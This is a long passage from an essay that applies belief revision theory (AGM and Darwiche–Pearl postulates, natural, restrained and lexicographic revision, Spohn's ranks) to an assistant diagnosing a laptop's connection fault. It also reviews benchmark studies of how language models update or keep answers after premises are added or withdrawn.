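On these figures, the assistant should return to the password, even though the driver is now more than twice as likely to be the cause. The second attempt is justified because it adds a check, which the assistant should explain to the user: "You may have typed an O for a zero, so please make the password visible this time." If that fails too, a third attempt at the password has about a 0.005 chance of success per minute, against 0.074 for the driver, so the assistant should move on to the driver.

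Retrying the password has only a small advantage. Trying it again with a check, then moving on to the driver and then the router, takes 11.8 minutes on average, compared with 12.3 for starting with the driver. If the checked attempt took four minutes instead of three, starting with the driver would be faster.

Asking the user to try again comes last because people tend to repeat their mistakes. Someone who has misread a character will probably misread it again, and "please re-enter your password" doesn't include an instruction to check the characters. If the mistake was a slip of the finger, though, a second try is likely to succeed. Repeating the request unchanged is a better choice than the driver if a user who went wrong once has a better than even chance of getting it right next time, but an assistant that doesn't know how the first attempt went wrong would rarely have grounds for assuming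 odds that good.

The ratio rule gives the order that takes the least effort only if exactly one component is at fault, the effort of each step does not depend on earlier steps, and the user makes no observations except those that are part of a repair. Home troubleshooting often violates these conditions. If a laptop has both a wrong password and a faulty driver, entering the right password will look like a failure because the laptop still won't connect. The effort of a step can also depend on earlier ones, since checking a second router setting takes only seconds once the user has logged in.

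The calculation also combines evidence from before and after the user changed something. Breese and Heckerman handle this through *persistence*, using two copies of the model, one for before the action and one for after, linked through whatever the action doesn't affect. In the laptop case, this means assuming that the driver and the router work as well after the password attempt as before. That assumption may be false if the user restarted the router in the meantime.

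The assistant could also ask a question. Breese and Heckerman's method, applied here to time, adds the time the question takes to the expected time for the repairs that would follow each answer, weighted by the answer's probability. Suppose the assistant asks whether the laptop rejected the password, that answering takes half a minute, and that the laptop rejects a password only when it is wrong. The user says yes with probability 0.23, and a three-minute checked attempt should follow. The user says no with probability 0.77, which rules out the password, and working through the driver and then the router takes 11.25 minutes on average. The expected total is 9.8 minutes, two fewer than the best plan without the question. If the laptop shows the same vague message whatever the fault, the answer doesn't help identify the fault, but asking takes only half a minute.

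A user can also test a different set-up. In Breese and Heckerman's example, a user whose computer won't print over a network tries printing locally. Here, the user could try connecting the laptop to a phone's hotspot. If it joins, the driver works, and if it doesn't, the driver is almost certainly the cause. If this test takes two minutes, the expected total is 10.1 minutes, nearly as good as with the question. Breese and Heckerman look only one such step ahead, because computing the best complete plan is intractable.

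De Kleer and Williams instead choose the measurement that is expected to leave the least *entropy*, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is high when many candidates are about equally likely and low when one stands out. This suits an engineer who wants to identify the fault in as few measurements as possible, but a person with a broken laptop mostly wants it to work and may not mind never learning what was wrong.

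When a repair step can do damage, the time it takes is a poor guide to how early to try it. Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions*, gave six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6, 991 questions from Reddit. Technicians with more than ten years' experience wrote reference solutions, and a language model graded the answers. The models often recommended risky recovery steps before the user had secured the data, and their advice on computers tended to be generic and omit critical next actions. All six made substantial errors in prioritising repairs. Each question described a problem from scratch, so the results concern first suggestions. After a user reports a failure, the right order also depends on what the failure showed, and I see no reason to expect models to find that easier.

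### What the user saw and what the user concluded

Users often add an explanation to their report, as in "Still no connection, so it must be the router." The assistant should nearly always accept that there was no connection, because the user saw this and the assistant didn't. The claim about the router is an inference, and the assistant may be better placed to judge it. Under the success postulate, the assistant would have to accept both claims.

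*Credibility limited revision* (Hansson, Fermé and colleagues, 2001) introduced several ways of revising beliefs without always accepting the input. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the basic idea is that the agent has a set of credible sentences. If the input is in that set, the agent revises its beliefs in the ordinary way; otherwise, it leaves them unchanged.

In *Credibility-Limited Revision Operators in Propositional Logic*, Booth, Fermé and colleagues (2012) describe a listener who believes Agathe when she says she is having lunch with her father today, but doesn't believe Bruno when he says he is having lunch with Queen Elizabeth II. In their formal account, the agent treats some possible situations as credible and accepts a sentence if it is true in at least one of them. The postulates don't mention credibility, but Booth and colleagues prove that any agent satisfying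 them behaves as if it had a set of credible situations. An experimenter could therefore try to infer the limits of what a conversational model will believe by recording which reports it accepts.

Under one of these postulates, *success monotonicity*, everything that follows from a credible sentence is also credible. In *Context-Based Belief Revision* (2025), Nicolas Schwind shows that this postulate can force an agent to refuse all information that contradicts its beliefs, however well supported. This happens if the agent refuses to accept the bare statement "your beliefs are wrong", because any contradictory information implies that statement.

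Schwind drops the postulate. In his example, Alice doesn't believe it when told only that her colleague Bob had lunch with the prime minister, but she does when she also hears that the prime minister visited their institute that day. The longer statement is more credible because it supplies a context. An assistant working this way could keep its diagnosis when a user writes only "you're wrong", but change it when the user adds "the laptop accepted the password and it joins my phone's hotspot without trouble".

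The theory is less useful for rejecting the claim about the router. Suppose that after the failure report the assistant believes only that the driver or the router is to blame. "It must be the router" is consistent with that belief, and both Booth and colleagues and Schwind keep the rule that an agent accepts whatever is consistent with what it believes. Schwind mentions relaxing this rule as a possible extension but doesn't pursue it. In their versions, a credibility limit rejects the claim about Bruno's lunch with the Queen but accepts an ordinary guess that is consistent with the agent's beliefs.

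*Selective revision*, which the Stanford entry also describes, suits the case better because it lets the agent accept part of a message. It applies a function f to the input before revising:

K ∘ p = K ∗ f(p)

Normally f(p) follows from p. If p is "there is still no connection and the router is the cause", f(p) can be "there is still no connection". The logic doesn't determine what f should remove. For failure reports, a sensible policy is to keep what the user could have seen and set aside what they inferred from it.

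A model can set a user's guess aside and still treat it as evidence, since users sometimes guess well. In the worked example, the driver was three times as likely as the router to be the cause after the first failure. If users are twice as likely to blame the router when it is the cause as when it isn't, the remark raises the router's probability (R) from 0.19 to 0.32 and lowers the driver's (D) to 0.48, so the driver is still more likely. The router would become the more likely cause only if that ratio were above three. If users blame the router equally often whatever the cause, the remark should not change the probabilities.

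The line between seeing and concluding isn't sharp. Duhem quotes the physiologist Claude Bernard's advice that experimenters should keep their theories out of their observations, and replies that in physics nobody can, because reading any instrument means trusting the theory behind it. "Still no connection" can also be partly a conclusion. The user may have seen only that a web page didn't load, in which case the laptop may have joined the network and the fault may lie with the internet provider. "It must be the router" can rest on an observation the user hasn't mentioned, such as a message on the router's page saying that it has blocked a device. The assistant can find out by asking what the screen shows and why the user suspects the router.

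## Revising repeatedly: how earlier refutations are kept or lost

Suppose the user re-enters the password and then reinstalls the driver, reporting after each step that the laptop is still offline. The assistant now has two failure reports, and its next suggestion should fit both. Theorists call revision by a sequence of inputs *iterated revision*. Each revision also changes how the agent will handle later inputs. The AGM postulates limit what the assistant may believe after the first report, but they do not specify how firmly it should hold those beliefs when the second arrives.

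### Why a belief set is not enough

For simplicity, the example assumes that exactly one of the three causes is at work, which leaves three possible situations, W, D and R. A *plausibility ordering* ranks possible situations from most to least plausible. An agent with such an ordering believes whatever is true in all the most plausible situations. After learning p, it believes whatever is true in all the most plausible of the situations where p holds. Booth and Meyer (2011), in *Admissible and Restrained Revision*, credit Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon with proving that revisions of this kind are exactly those that satisfy the AGM postulates.

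The assistant starts with the order W (password), D (driver), R (router). It believes the password is the cause, and if it learns "not W" it will believe the driver is the cause instead. An assistant with the order W, R, D has the same belief set but would switch to the router.

The current belief set and the new report are not always enough to determine what an assistant should believe next. Suppose one assistant suspects the driver and another suspects the router. The user tells both that the screen says "incorrect password", and both conclude W, so their belief sets are now identical. The user then writes that the message was about a neighbour's network and that the password is fine. The first assistant should go back to suspecting the driver and the second to suspecting the router, but a fixed rule that uses only the belief set and the report would give both the same new beliefs.

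In *Iterated Belief Revision, Revised*, Jin and Thielscher (2006) credit Michael Freund and Daniel Lehmann with first pointing out this conflict between going back in the natural way and treating revision as a function of belief sets. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl avoid it by revising an *epistemic state*, which contains the agent's beliefs and whatever determines how the agent will change them. A plausibility ordering can serve this purpose. In *On Strengthening the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, Booth and Chandler note that critics find it too strong to say that an epistemic state is only an ordering. The critics have a point in the laptop case, since the order D, W, R doesn't show whether the user has already tried the password or the assistant merely considers it the second most likely cause.

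### The Darwiche–Pearl postulates

Darwiche and Pearl (1997), in *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, argued that the AGM postulates do too little to preserve *conditional beliefs*, such as "if it isn't the password, it's the driver", and so permit improper responses to a series of observations. They added four postulates. In the table, E is the epistemic state, B(E) is the set of beliefs it gives rise to, and E ∗ p ∗ q is the result of revising E by p and then by q. The symbol ⊨ means "logically implies". A p-situation is one where p is true.

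| | In symbols | In words | On the ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | If q ⊨ p, then B(E ∗ p ∗ q) = B(E ∗ q) | If the second report implies the first, the agent ends up believing what it would have believed on the second alone. | The p-situations keep their order among themselves. |
| C2 | If q ⊨ ¬p, then B(E ∗ p ∗ q) = B(E ∗ q) | The same holds if the second report contradicts the first. | The ¬p-situations keep their order among themselves. |
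| C3 | If p ∈ B(E ∗ q), then p ∈ B(E ∗ p ∗ q) | If q alone would lead the agent to believe p, the agent still believes p after learning p and then q. | A p-situation that was more plausible than a ¬p-situation stays more plausible. |
| C4 | If ¬p ∉ B(E ∗ q), then ¬p ∉ B(E ∗ p ∗ q) | If q alone would not lead the agent to reject p, learning p first does not change that. | A p-situation that was at least as plausible as a ¬p-situation stays at least as plausible. |

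"The password is the cause" and "the password is fine" contradict each other, so under C2 each assistant should end up with the beliefs it would have held after receiving only the second message. This is why one assistant returns to the driver and the other to the router.

### Back to the password

When the user reports "not W", the AGM postulates put D at the top of the new order. The Darwiche–Pearl postulates don't settle the order of the other two situations, W and R. C1 and C2 apply only to pairs in which "not W" is true in both situations or false in both, and it is true in R and false in W. C3 and C4 would preserve R's lead over W, but R never had one. The assistant may therefore rank W above R, below it or level with it.

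Three well-known methods choose as follows:

| Method | Start | After "not W" | After "not D" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural revision | W, D, R | D, W, R | W, D, R |
| Restrained revision | W, D, R | D, W, R | W, D, R |
| Lexicographic revision | W, D, R | D, R, W | R, W, D |

*Natural revision* moves the most plausible situations that fit the user's report to the top of the ranking and keeps the rest in their old order. It comes from Craig Boutilier's work in the early 1990s, including the technical report *Sequences of Revisions* (1992). *Lexicographic revision*, which Abhaya Nayak introduced, ranks every situation that fits the user's report above every one that doesn't, and keeps the old order within each group.

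Under natural revision, the assistant returns to the password after the second failure, even though the user refuted that hypothesis first. Its hypotheses are also back in the order it started with. If the user keeps trying its suggestions and reporting failures, the assistant will alternate between the driver and the password and never get to the router. At every step it accepts the latest report, stays consistent and satisfies all four Darwiche–Pearl postulates.

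If the user had reported both failures in one message, every method that satisfies the AGM postulates would have identified the router as the problem, because R is the only situation that fits "not W and not D". An assistant that uses natural revision can therefore give different answers to the same information depending on whether the user sends it in one message or two.

The postulate that forbids the return to W is *recalcitrance*:

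If q does not imply ¬p, then p ∈ B(E ∗ p ∗ q)

Recalcitrance requires the agent to keep the first report unless the second logically contradicts it. "Not D" doesn't contradict "not W", because the router (R) could be the cause, so the assistant must still believe "not W" and conclude R. Lexicographic revision is the only method that satisfies recalcitrance along with C1, C2 and the AGM postulates.

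### A weaker protection for earlier reports

More generally, natural revision can discard an earlier belief that the new report gives no reason to doubt. In Darwiche and Pearl's example, observers think a strange animal is a bird, then see that it is red, and then hear from an expert that it isn't a bird. Under natural revision, they can stop believing that it is red. Hans Rott complained that the last report but one is "treated with utter disrespect". In the laptop case, the user might mention that a phone works on the same network and then report that the password fix failed. The assistant could then forget that the phone works, although this is unrelated to the failed fix and would help it judge the router.

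Booth and Meyer, and independently Jin and Thielscher, proposed a postulate to prevent this. It is usually known as *independence*:

If ¬p ∉ B(E ∗ q), then p ∈ B(E ∗ p ∗ q)

If the agent would not have rejected p on learning q alone, it must still believe p after learning p and then q. In the plausibility ordering, if a p-situation was at least as plausible as a ¬p-situation, learning p makes the p-situation strictly more plausible than the ¬p-situation. For example, suppose the assistant learns that the phone works and then that the password is not the cause. Learning about the password alone would not have led it to deny that the phone works, so it still believes that the phone works.

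Independence also answers an objection to C2. Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez imagine someone who learns that the adder and the multiplier in a circuit both work, and later that the adder doesn't. The later report contradicts the earlier one taken as a whole, so under C2 the person also stops believing that the multiplier works. Jin and Thielscher reply that C2 is right for a single indivisible claim, and that if the person had learned the two facts one after the other, independence would have preserved the belief about the multiplier. A user who writes "the driver and the router are both fine" is usually making two claims, so the assistant should separate them before it revises its beliefs. It will then still believe that the router is fine if the driver later turns out to be faulty.

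Booth and Meyer call a method *admissible* if it satisfies C1, C2, independence and a slightly strengthened version of the AGM postulates. Natural revision is not admissible, so they replace it with *restrained revision*, the admissible method that changes the ordering least. Restrained revision works like natural revision, except that when two situations were equally plausible and only one fits the report, that one becomes more plausible than the other.

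The order W, D, R had no ties, so restrained revision returns to the password just as natural revision does. Independence doesn't protect "not W" from "not D" here, because at the start, learning only that the driver was not the cause would have left the assistant believing that the password was. Booth and Meyer say that two reports *counteract* each other if each alone would lead the agent to reject the other. "Not W" and "not D" counteract each other in this way, and restrained revision always gives up the earlier of two such reports, so it has to return to the password.

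### What the assistant has to give up

After the second failure, the assistant can't consistently keep all its beliefs. The user has reported "not W" and "not D", but the assistant initially believed that the cause was W or D because it thought the router was an unlikely cause. The success postulate requires the assistant to accept the latest report, so it has to give up either the user's first report or its own view that the router was fine. It gives up the first report under natural and restrained revision, and its view about the router under lexicographic revision.

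It isn't always right to keep the report. Jin and Thielscher give the example of Alice, whose parents taught her that liars are not good people. After a first date, she believes that Bob is good. A reliable friend then tells her that Bob is a liar. Under recalcitrance, Alice must go on believing that Bob is good and reject what her parents taught her, however firmly she believed it. It seems at least as reasonable for her to give up her impression from the date. The assistant would be in a similar position if it had excellent grounds for trusting the router, such as a settings page showing an empty list of blocked devices.

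Restrained revision errs in the other direction. Booth and Meyer describe a teacher who believes that one of the boys in a class won a mathematics competition. The teacher interviews the boys one by one, and each says that either he or one of the girls won. Two such statements, if true, already imply that a girl won. But under restrained revision, the teacher believes each boy in turn to be the winner and ends with the last one, because each statement on its own is consistent with the teacher's initial beliefs. Booth and Meyer prove that when this is true of every report, restrained revision keeps the whole initial belief set.

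An assistant that begins by believing the fault is somewhere in the laptop, without favouring the password or the driver, would do the same. "Not W" and "not D" are each consistent with that belief. Under restrained revision, the assistant would never look at the router, however many of these reports it received.

Booth and Meyer conclude that an agent should choose its method to suit the context and the source of the information. I think lexicographic revision is the better default for failure reports, because the first report describes something that happened, whereas the low initial ranking of the router was a guess about laptops in general. Results about learning also support this choice. *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl* (Aravanis, 2025) cites work by Alexandru Baltag, Nina Gierasimczuk and Sonja Smets showing that, under suitable assumptions, lexicographic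 revision will reach the truth wherever any learning method could. Natural revision in general will not, though later work found exceptions, including finite cases where the agent could observe the negation of anything it can observe. That exception is little help to an assistant that only hears which fixes failed, because nobody tells it directly that the router is to blame.

Lexicographic revision can still lose a refutation eventually. If the user then rules out the router too, the order becomes W, D, R, and the assistant goes back to the password. When the reports together exclude every hypothesis, this method gives up the oldest report. Adding "something else" to the bottom of the original list would avoid this, because that hypothesis would rank first after the third failure.

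Lexicographic revision also can't make two situations equally plausible if they weren't before, although it can reverse their order (Liberatore, 2025, *Iterated belief revision*). An assistant that uses it on the order W, D, R will always rank one explanation first, even when it would be sensible to conclude that the password and the router are about equally likely and ask a question.

### How much to trust a report

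Natural, restrained and lexicographic revision treat all reports alike. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn replaced the ordering with numbers, so that reports can differ in strength. Every situation has a *rank*, a whole number that measures how implausible it is. The agent believes what is true in all situations of rank 0.

Jin and Thielscher give a version of Spohn's rule for learning p with strength m:

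- For each situation where p is true, subtract the lowest rank that any such situation had. At least one of them then has rank 0.
- For each situation where p is false, add m.

W, D and R start with ranks 0, 1 and 2. The lowest rank among the situations other than W is 1, so when the user reports "not W", D falls to 0 and R to 1, while W rises to m. The table shows the results for reports of strength 2 and strength 1.

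| | W | D | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| "Not W", strength 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Then "not D", strength 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| "Not W", strength 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Then "not D", strength 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the user's reports are strong evidence, the assistant concludes that the router is the cause. If they are weak evidence, W and R remain equally likely, and the assistant should find a way to tell them apart.

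More generally, after the first report W has rank m, and R's rank equals the initial gap between R and D. The assistant returns to W if m is smaller than that gap. Suppose the router began at rank 5 because the laptop had been using the same network that morning. The gap is then 4, so even reports of strength 3 would send the assistant back to the password. This is the right result, because a typing mistake is more plausible than a router that has suddenly begun to block the laptop.

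The probabilities in the earlier worked example lead to the same conclusion. The password (W), driver (D) and router (R) started at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and users mistyped the password one time in five. If the user then reinstalls the driver without success, and we assume that reinstalling always cures a faulty one, D is ruled out. This leaves weights of 0.12 for W and 0.1 for R, so the password is the more likely cause, by 0.55 to 0.45. The assistant should return to W whenever users mistype more than one time in six. If the user has also made the second, checked attempt, the weight of W is 0.006, and the router is the more likely cause, by 0.94 to 0.06.

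A model that returns to an earlier hypothesis should change its instructions rather than repeat them. If the password is the cause after all, the first attempt must have gone wrong, so the next suggestion should include a way to catch the mistake, such as making the password visible.

In Jin and Thielscher's version, the strengths of repeated reports add up. If the user reports "not W" twice with strength 1, W rises to rank 2, and a later "not D" leaves the router as the only suspect. Under Spohn's original rule, the second report would leave W at rank 1, because a report's strength sets how firmly the agent believes it afterwards. Jin and Thielscher think adding strengths suits reports from independent sources. Two attempts by one user with the same out-of-date label are not independent, so Spohn's rule would work better for the assistant in that case.

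### When the fix changes the laptop

All of these methods assume that the laptop stays the same between reports. But reinstalling the driver might delete the laptop's saved networks and their passwords. The laptop could then be offline because it no longer has a password, even though the first report correctly ruled out a wrong one. Asking the user to enter the password again would be reasonable because the reinstallation may have deleted it.

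Here the world has changed, so the assistant needs to update its beliefs as well as revise them. Katsuno and Mendelzon distinguished the two operations in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*. Revision picks the most plausible of all the situations where the new information is true. Update takes each situation the agent thought possible, finds the nearest one where the new information is true, and collects the results.

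To apply this to the laptop, the assistant has to attach times to its hypotheses. Let W₁ be "a wrong password was keeping the laptop offline before the driver was reinstalled" and W₂ be "a wrong or missing password is keeping it offline now". The first failure report remains evidence against W₁. It counts against W₂ only if the assistant assumes that the reinstallation left the stored password unchanged, an instance of the persistence that Breese and Heckerman build into their troubleshooting model. If the assistant drops that assumption, it can reconsider W₂ without retracting its conclusion about W₁.

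An assistant that only updated its beliefs would not troubleshoot well either. Update changes each possible situation separately, so new information can never show that the agent was wrong about how things stood before the change. If the assistant had been convinced that the driver was faulty, it would blame the failure on something that happened during the reinstallation and never learn that the driver had been sound. Friedman and Halpern (1994), in *A Knowledge-Based Framework for Belief Change, Part II*, found that Katsuno and Mendelzon's version of update rests on several strong assumptions that may limit its use in AI. An assistant needs to combine update with revision, first working out what the fix could have changed and then revising its beliefs to fit what the user saw.

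### Tests on language models

At least one benchmark, *AGM-Bench*, scores language models directly against these postulates. Its 2,400 synthetic reasoning problems, of controlled logical complexity, cover six AGM-style postulates, including success, consistency and vacuity, and the Darwiche–Pearl postulates. All seven frontier models tested satisfied success and consistency at high rates. But an assistant that alternates forever between the password and the driver would pass both of those tests and the Darwiche–Pearl tests too, so even a perfect score would not show that a model keeps earlier refutations.

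A better test for failure reports would use recalcitrance. An experimenter could give a model the three causes in order of likelihood, state that exactly one is at work, and report the two failures in separate messages in some conversations and in a single message in others. If the model named the router only when both reports arrived in a single message, it would be treating the first report as natural revision does. The experimenter would also have to vary how carefully the user carried out the first fix, since returning to the password is sometimes correct. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) examines how models' beliefs develop as evidence accumulates over several turns, but uses probability instead of these postulates.

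A language model reads the whole transcript before each reply, so it receives both reports together every time, and one might expect it to have little trouble here. Lehmann proposed a theory of revision that works in a similar way. As Jin and Thielscher describe it, the agent's state is the list of everything it has learned, and the agent revises by adding a sentence to the end. The difficulty lies in deriving a set of beliefs from that list. Lehmann used a ranking that the reports don't alter, somewhat as a conversation doesn't alter a model's weights.

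His method still goes back to the password. It uses a series of widening sets of situations, which for the laptop would be {W}, {W, D} and {W, D, R}. With each report, the agent moves outward only as far as it must to find a situation that fits that report. "Not W" takes it to the second set, where it finds D. W is in the same set and fits "Not D", so the agent stays there and settles on W. Although it has both reports on its list, it never reaches the set that contains the router.

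## Keeping a conclusion when one of its reasons is withdrawn

Users sometimes correct their own reports. Suppose a user says that re-entering the password didn't help and that the laptop couldn't join a phone's hotspot either. The assistant concludes that the driver is faulty. The user then writes, "Sorry, I never saved the new password, so ignore that attempt." Taking back a reason for a conclusion without denying the conclusion is called *support withdrawal*. The assistant should disregard the password attempt but still suspect the driver, because the failed hotspot test is evidence of a driver fault even without the password attempt.

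Let A be "the password attempt failed", B "the hotspot test failed" and D "the driver is faulty". For simplicity, suppose that the assistant's belief base contains A, B, "if A, then D" and "if B, then D". Removing A is a contraction, but D still follows from B and "if B, then D". D loses its justification only if the user withdraws B as well. A program that works this way has to record which reasons support each conclusion, as Jon Doyle's 1979 truth maintenance system did.

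Withdrawing one reason can still make the conclusion less certain. The table below uses the starting probabilities and the rate of typing mistakes from the earlier worked example. It also assumes that a laptop with a faulty driver never joins the hotspot and that one with a working driver fails to join one time in twenty.

| Reports the user stands by | Password | Driver | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
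| Both | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| Hotspot test only | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Password attempt only | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.19 |
| Neither | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The driver remains the most likely explanation until the user has withdrawn both reports. If the user withdraws only one by saying "ignore that attempt", the assistant should be slightly less confident but give the same advice. The experiments below mostly score answers, so they would not detect an assistant that gave the right advice with the wrong confidence.

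### Scoring change and persistence separately

A model that changes its answer whenever the user says anything gets a perfect score on a test made up only of cases where the answer should change. Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024), in *Belief Revision*, therefore reported accuracy separately for cases where the model should update its conclusion and cases where it should maintain it. Their dataset, Belief-R, adapts an experiment on human reasoning that the psychologist Ruth Byrne published in 1989.

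In one example, the model is given the premises that a woman will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and that she has one. It should conclude that she will study late. It is then given one of two further premises. The first is that she will study late if she has textbooks to read. This only gives another possible reason, so the conclusion stands. The second is that she will study late if the library stays open. This suggests a condition that may not hold, so the expected answer becomes that she may or may not study late.

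Wilie and colleagues also averaged the two accuracies, and the best of about thirty models reached roughly 50 per cent, the score a model would get by never changing its answer. Models that were good at updating tended to be poor at maintaining, and asking them to write out their reasoning made little difference. The models tested, which included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet, are long out of date.

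The answer key is also open to dispute. The question is what "necessarily had to follow", and in classical logic it still follows that she will study late, because the premise about opening hours doesn't cancel the one about the essay. The expected answer depends on reading the open library as a requirement, as most of the human annotators did. Some of the models that failed to update may have taken the premises literally. Later benchmarks avoid this problem by using rules that fix the correct answer, and several of them keep the separate scores.

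### Giving up an answer that still has support

Unlike Belief-R, which only adds premises, *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* by Bumjin Park, Jiyu Lim and Jaesik Choi tests what models do when premises are withdrawn. The researchers tested ten open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters. Each model first read some evidence and answered a question. The user then withdrew part of the evidence and asked the question again, with the withdrawn evidence and the model's first answer still in the transcript.

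The simplest task is to choose one of three candidates, taking the one who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. Suppose A scores 7, B scores 9 and C scores 5, and B has priority, so the answer is B. If the user then withdraws "B has priority", the answer is still B, because B has the highest score. In the matching item, A and B swap scores, so the same withdrawal should change the answer to A.

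The other three tasks adapt existing benchmarks. In bAbI, the model works out where a person is from reports of their movements. In FOLIO and ProofWriter, it decides from a set of premises whether a statement is true, false or unknown. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers when models reply either directly or after writing a brief reason.

| Task | First answer | Should stay: direct | Should stay: with reason | Should change: direct | Should change: with reason |
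|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority and scores | 100.0 | 46.7 | 74.5 | 93.1 | 91.8 |
| bAbI | 76.1 | 64.5 | 79.8 | 56.4 | 80.1 |
| FOLIO | 63.1 | 30.9 | 53.5 | 81.3 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 28.6 | 41.2 | 42.3 | 58.4 |

On the priority task, the models began with perfect scores and then abandoned more than half of the answers they should have kept. Their score of 93.1 per cent on answers that should change overstates how well they revise. A model that wrongly strikes out B along with B's priority will pick the best of the other two candidates, which is the correct choice whenever the answer should change. OLMo 3 7B scored 0.2 per cent when the answer should stay and 98.9 per cent when it should change, almost exactly what this mistake would produce.

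The mistake also appears in written reasoning. In one item, candidate S had priority and the highest score, with 837 to X's 774 and U's 701. After the user withdrew S's priority, Gemma 3 27B correctly wrote that it should now go by the scores, but then wrote that "X has the highest score at 774".

None of the ten models scored close to the average of 46.7 per cent. Five kept the right answer less than 30 per cent of the time and five more than 60 per cent, with Qwen3-32B keeping it 97.8 per cent of the time. But success on this task didn't carry over to harder ones. On FOLIO, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 82.2 per cent to 40.8 per cent after a withdrawal that should not have changed the answer. Such a withdrawal might take back "Anna is a teacher" when the question is whether Milo the cat is an animal.

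The FOLIO and ProofWriter figures should be read with some caution. Many first answers were already wrong, so the later errors reflect weak logic as well as poor revision. The FOLIO test also derives its 500 base cases from only 24 originals by renaming, reordering and negating. In both tasks, "Unknown" is the right answer whenever the answer should change, so a model could score well on those cases by answering "Unknown" after every withdrawal. In bAbI, the model has to name a different place when the answer should change, and the models did slightly worse on those cases than on cases where the answer should stay the same.

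### Reasoning, instructions and fine-tuning

Having models write a brief reason before answering raised accuracy on the priority task from 46.7 to 74.5 per cent in cases where the answer should stay the same. The gains varied widely between models. Qwen3-14B rose from 17.1 to 97.5 per cent, but Mistral 7B rose only from 5.4 to 9.0. Gemma 3 4B improved from 61.7 to 97.5 per cent in these cases but fell from 55.8 to 43.2 per cent when the answer should change.

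A model that writes out its reasoning can still overlook the remaining reason for a conclusion. In one ProofWriter case, the premises state that the bald eagle is big, that it is blue, and that if it is big then it is blue. The user withdraws the statement that it is blue, along with two irrelevant rules. The eagle is still blue, because it is big. Park and colleagues chose this case because many models failed it, and all five models whose reasoning they print wrongly answered "Unknown" or "False". "False" is the worse answer, because it treats withdrawing a statement as denying it.

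Instructing models to reassess their answers improved accuracy only slightly. Across five of the models, in cases where the answer should stay the same, telling them to judge from the remaining evidence raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for general advice to be careful. On the priority task, the gains were 8.6 and 7.0 points, so most of the improvement there may have come from simply asking for care. On FOLIO, both instructions slightly lowered accuracy. These comparisons are rough because the models' first answers in the runs without instructions came from a separate set of conversations.

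Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of a task, worked much better. Park and colleagues used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. They trained each of five models separately on each task, using 500 to 1,000 examples with correct final answers but no reasoning. In cases where the answer should stay the same, average accuracy on the task used for training rose by 31.5 to 53.2 percentage points. Qwen3-14B went from 17.1 to 99.8 per cent on the priority task without writing out any reasoning.

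Much less of this carried over to other tasks. When the answer should stay the same, training on the priority task alone raised average accuracy by 6.0 points on FOLIO, 5.8 on bAbI and 2.0 on ProofWriter, though Llama 3.1 8B got 10.8 points worse on FOLIO. When the answer should change, the FOLIO average fell by 3.6 points. The models may have learned to compare all three scores after a withdrawal, which doesn't help them work out, for example, whether an eagle is blue. Training one model on all four tasks in turn improved it on all four, but it sometimes lost some of its gains when earlier examples were not replayed.

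### Holding on to an answer that has lost its support

In *DeltaLogic*, Dhanda (2026) found mostly the opposite error. Each test gives a model some premises and a question, makes one small edit to the premises, and asks again. The edit adds support for the conclusion, removes support, adds a fact that defeats the conclusion, or adds something irrelevant. Dhanda reports two error rates for the tests that the model got right at first. *Inertia* is the share of answers that should have changed but didn't, and *over-flip* is the share that changed when they should have stayed the same.

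| Model | Episodes | Right at first | Right after the edit | Inertia | Over-flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30 | 67% | 47% | 60% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 20 | 65% | 45% | 60% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 20 | 95% | 85% | 20% | 10% |

Qwen3-1.7B answered every episode correctly when the edit added support, but none when the edit removed support or added a defeating fact. The smaller Qwen3-0.6B answered "Uncertain" to everything after the edit. That was the correct answer when support was removed, so the model scored well on those episodes without revising anything.

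With only 20 episodes, a single answer changes a rate by at least five percentage points. The error rates are based on even fewer episodes because they exclude those the model got wrong at first. The models were also small and wrote no reasoning. Dhanda's program recorded whichever of "True", "False" and "Uncertain" they gave the highest probability. The results are enough to show that inertia occurs, but not to estimate how common it is.

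Both studies tested Qwen3-4B, so a difference between models can't fully explain the apparent conflict between their results. In DeltaLogic, the model failed every ProofWriter episode that removed support. Park and colleagues found that it correctly moved to "Unknown" in only 15.4 per cent of such cases on ProofWriter, though some of its errors may have been switches between "True" and "False". On the priority task, it always changed its answer when it should have, but kept it only 29.2 per cent of the time when it should have. The studies therefore roughly agree on ProofWriter, and much of the apparent conflict comes from the other tasks.

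Whenever DeltaLogic removes support for a conclusion, the right answer becomes "Uncertain". It has no cases where one reason is withdrawn and another remains, so it can't detect the error that Park and colleagues found most often. Its tests of whether a model keeps its answer add an irrelevant fact, which gives the model little reason to doubt that answer.

The wording of the change may matter too. Park and colleagues had the user name the withdrawn statement, and "Withdraw 'B has priority'" draws attention to B as well as to the priority. DeltaLogic gives the model the edited premises without pointing out that anything was removed. A model might change too much after an explicit withdrawal and too little after a silent edit. An experimenter could test this by presenting the same items both ways, with and without a second reason for the answer. If wording has this effect, a user who writes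 "ignore that attempt" risks losing a sound diagnosis, while one who pastes in a corrected description of the problem risks getting the old diagnosis back.

### Tests on stronger models

In *ReviseQA*, Helwe, AlRashed and Orabona changed the facts and rules of a logic problem over several turns and found that models often failed to stay consistent. But according to Park and colleagues, ReviseQA removes premises only when the answer should change, so, like DeltaLogic, it doesn't test whether models keep an answer that still holds after a premise is removed.

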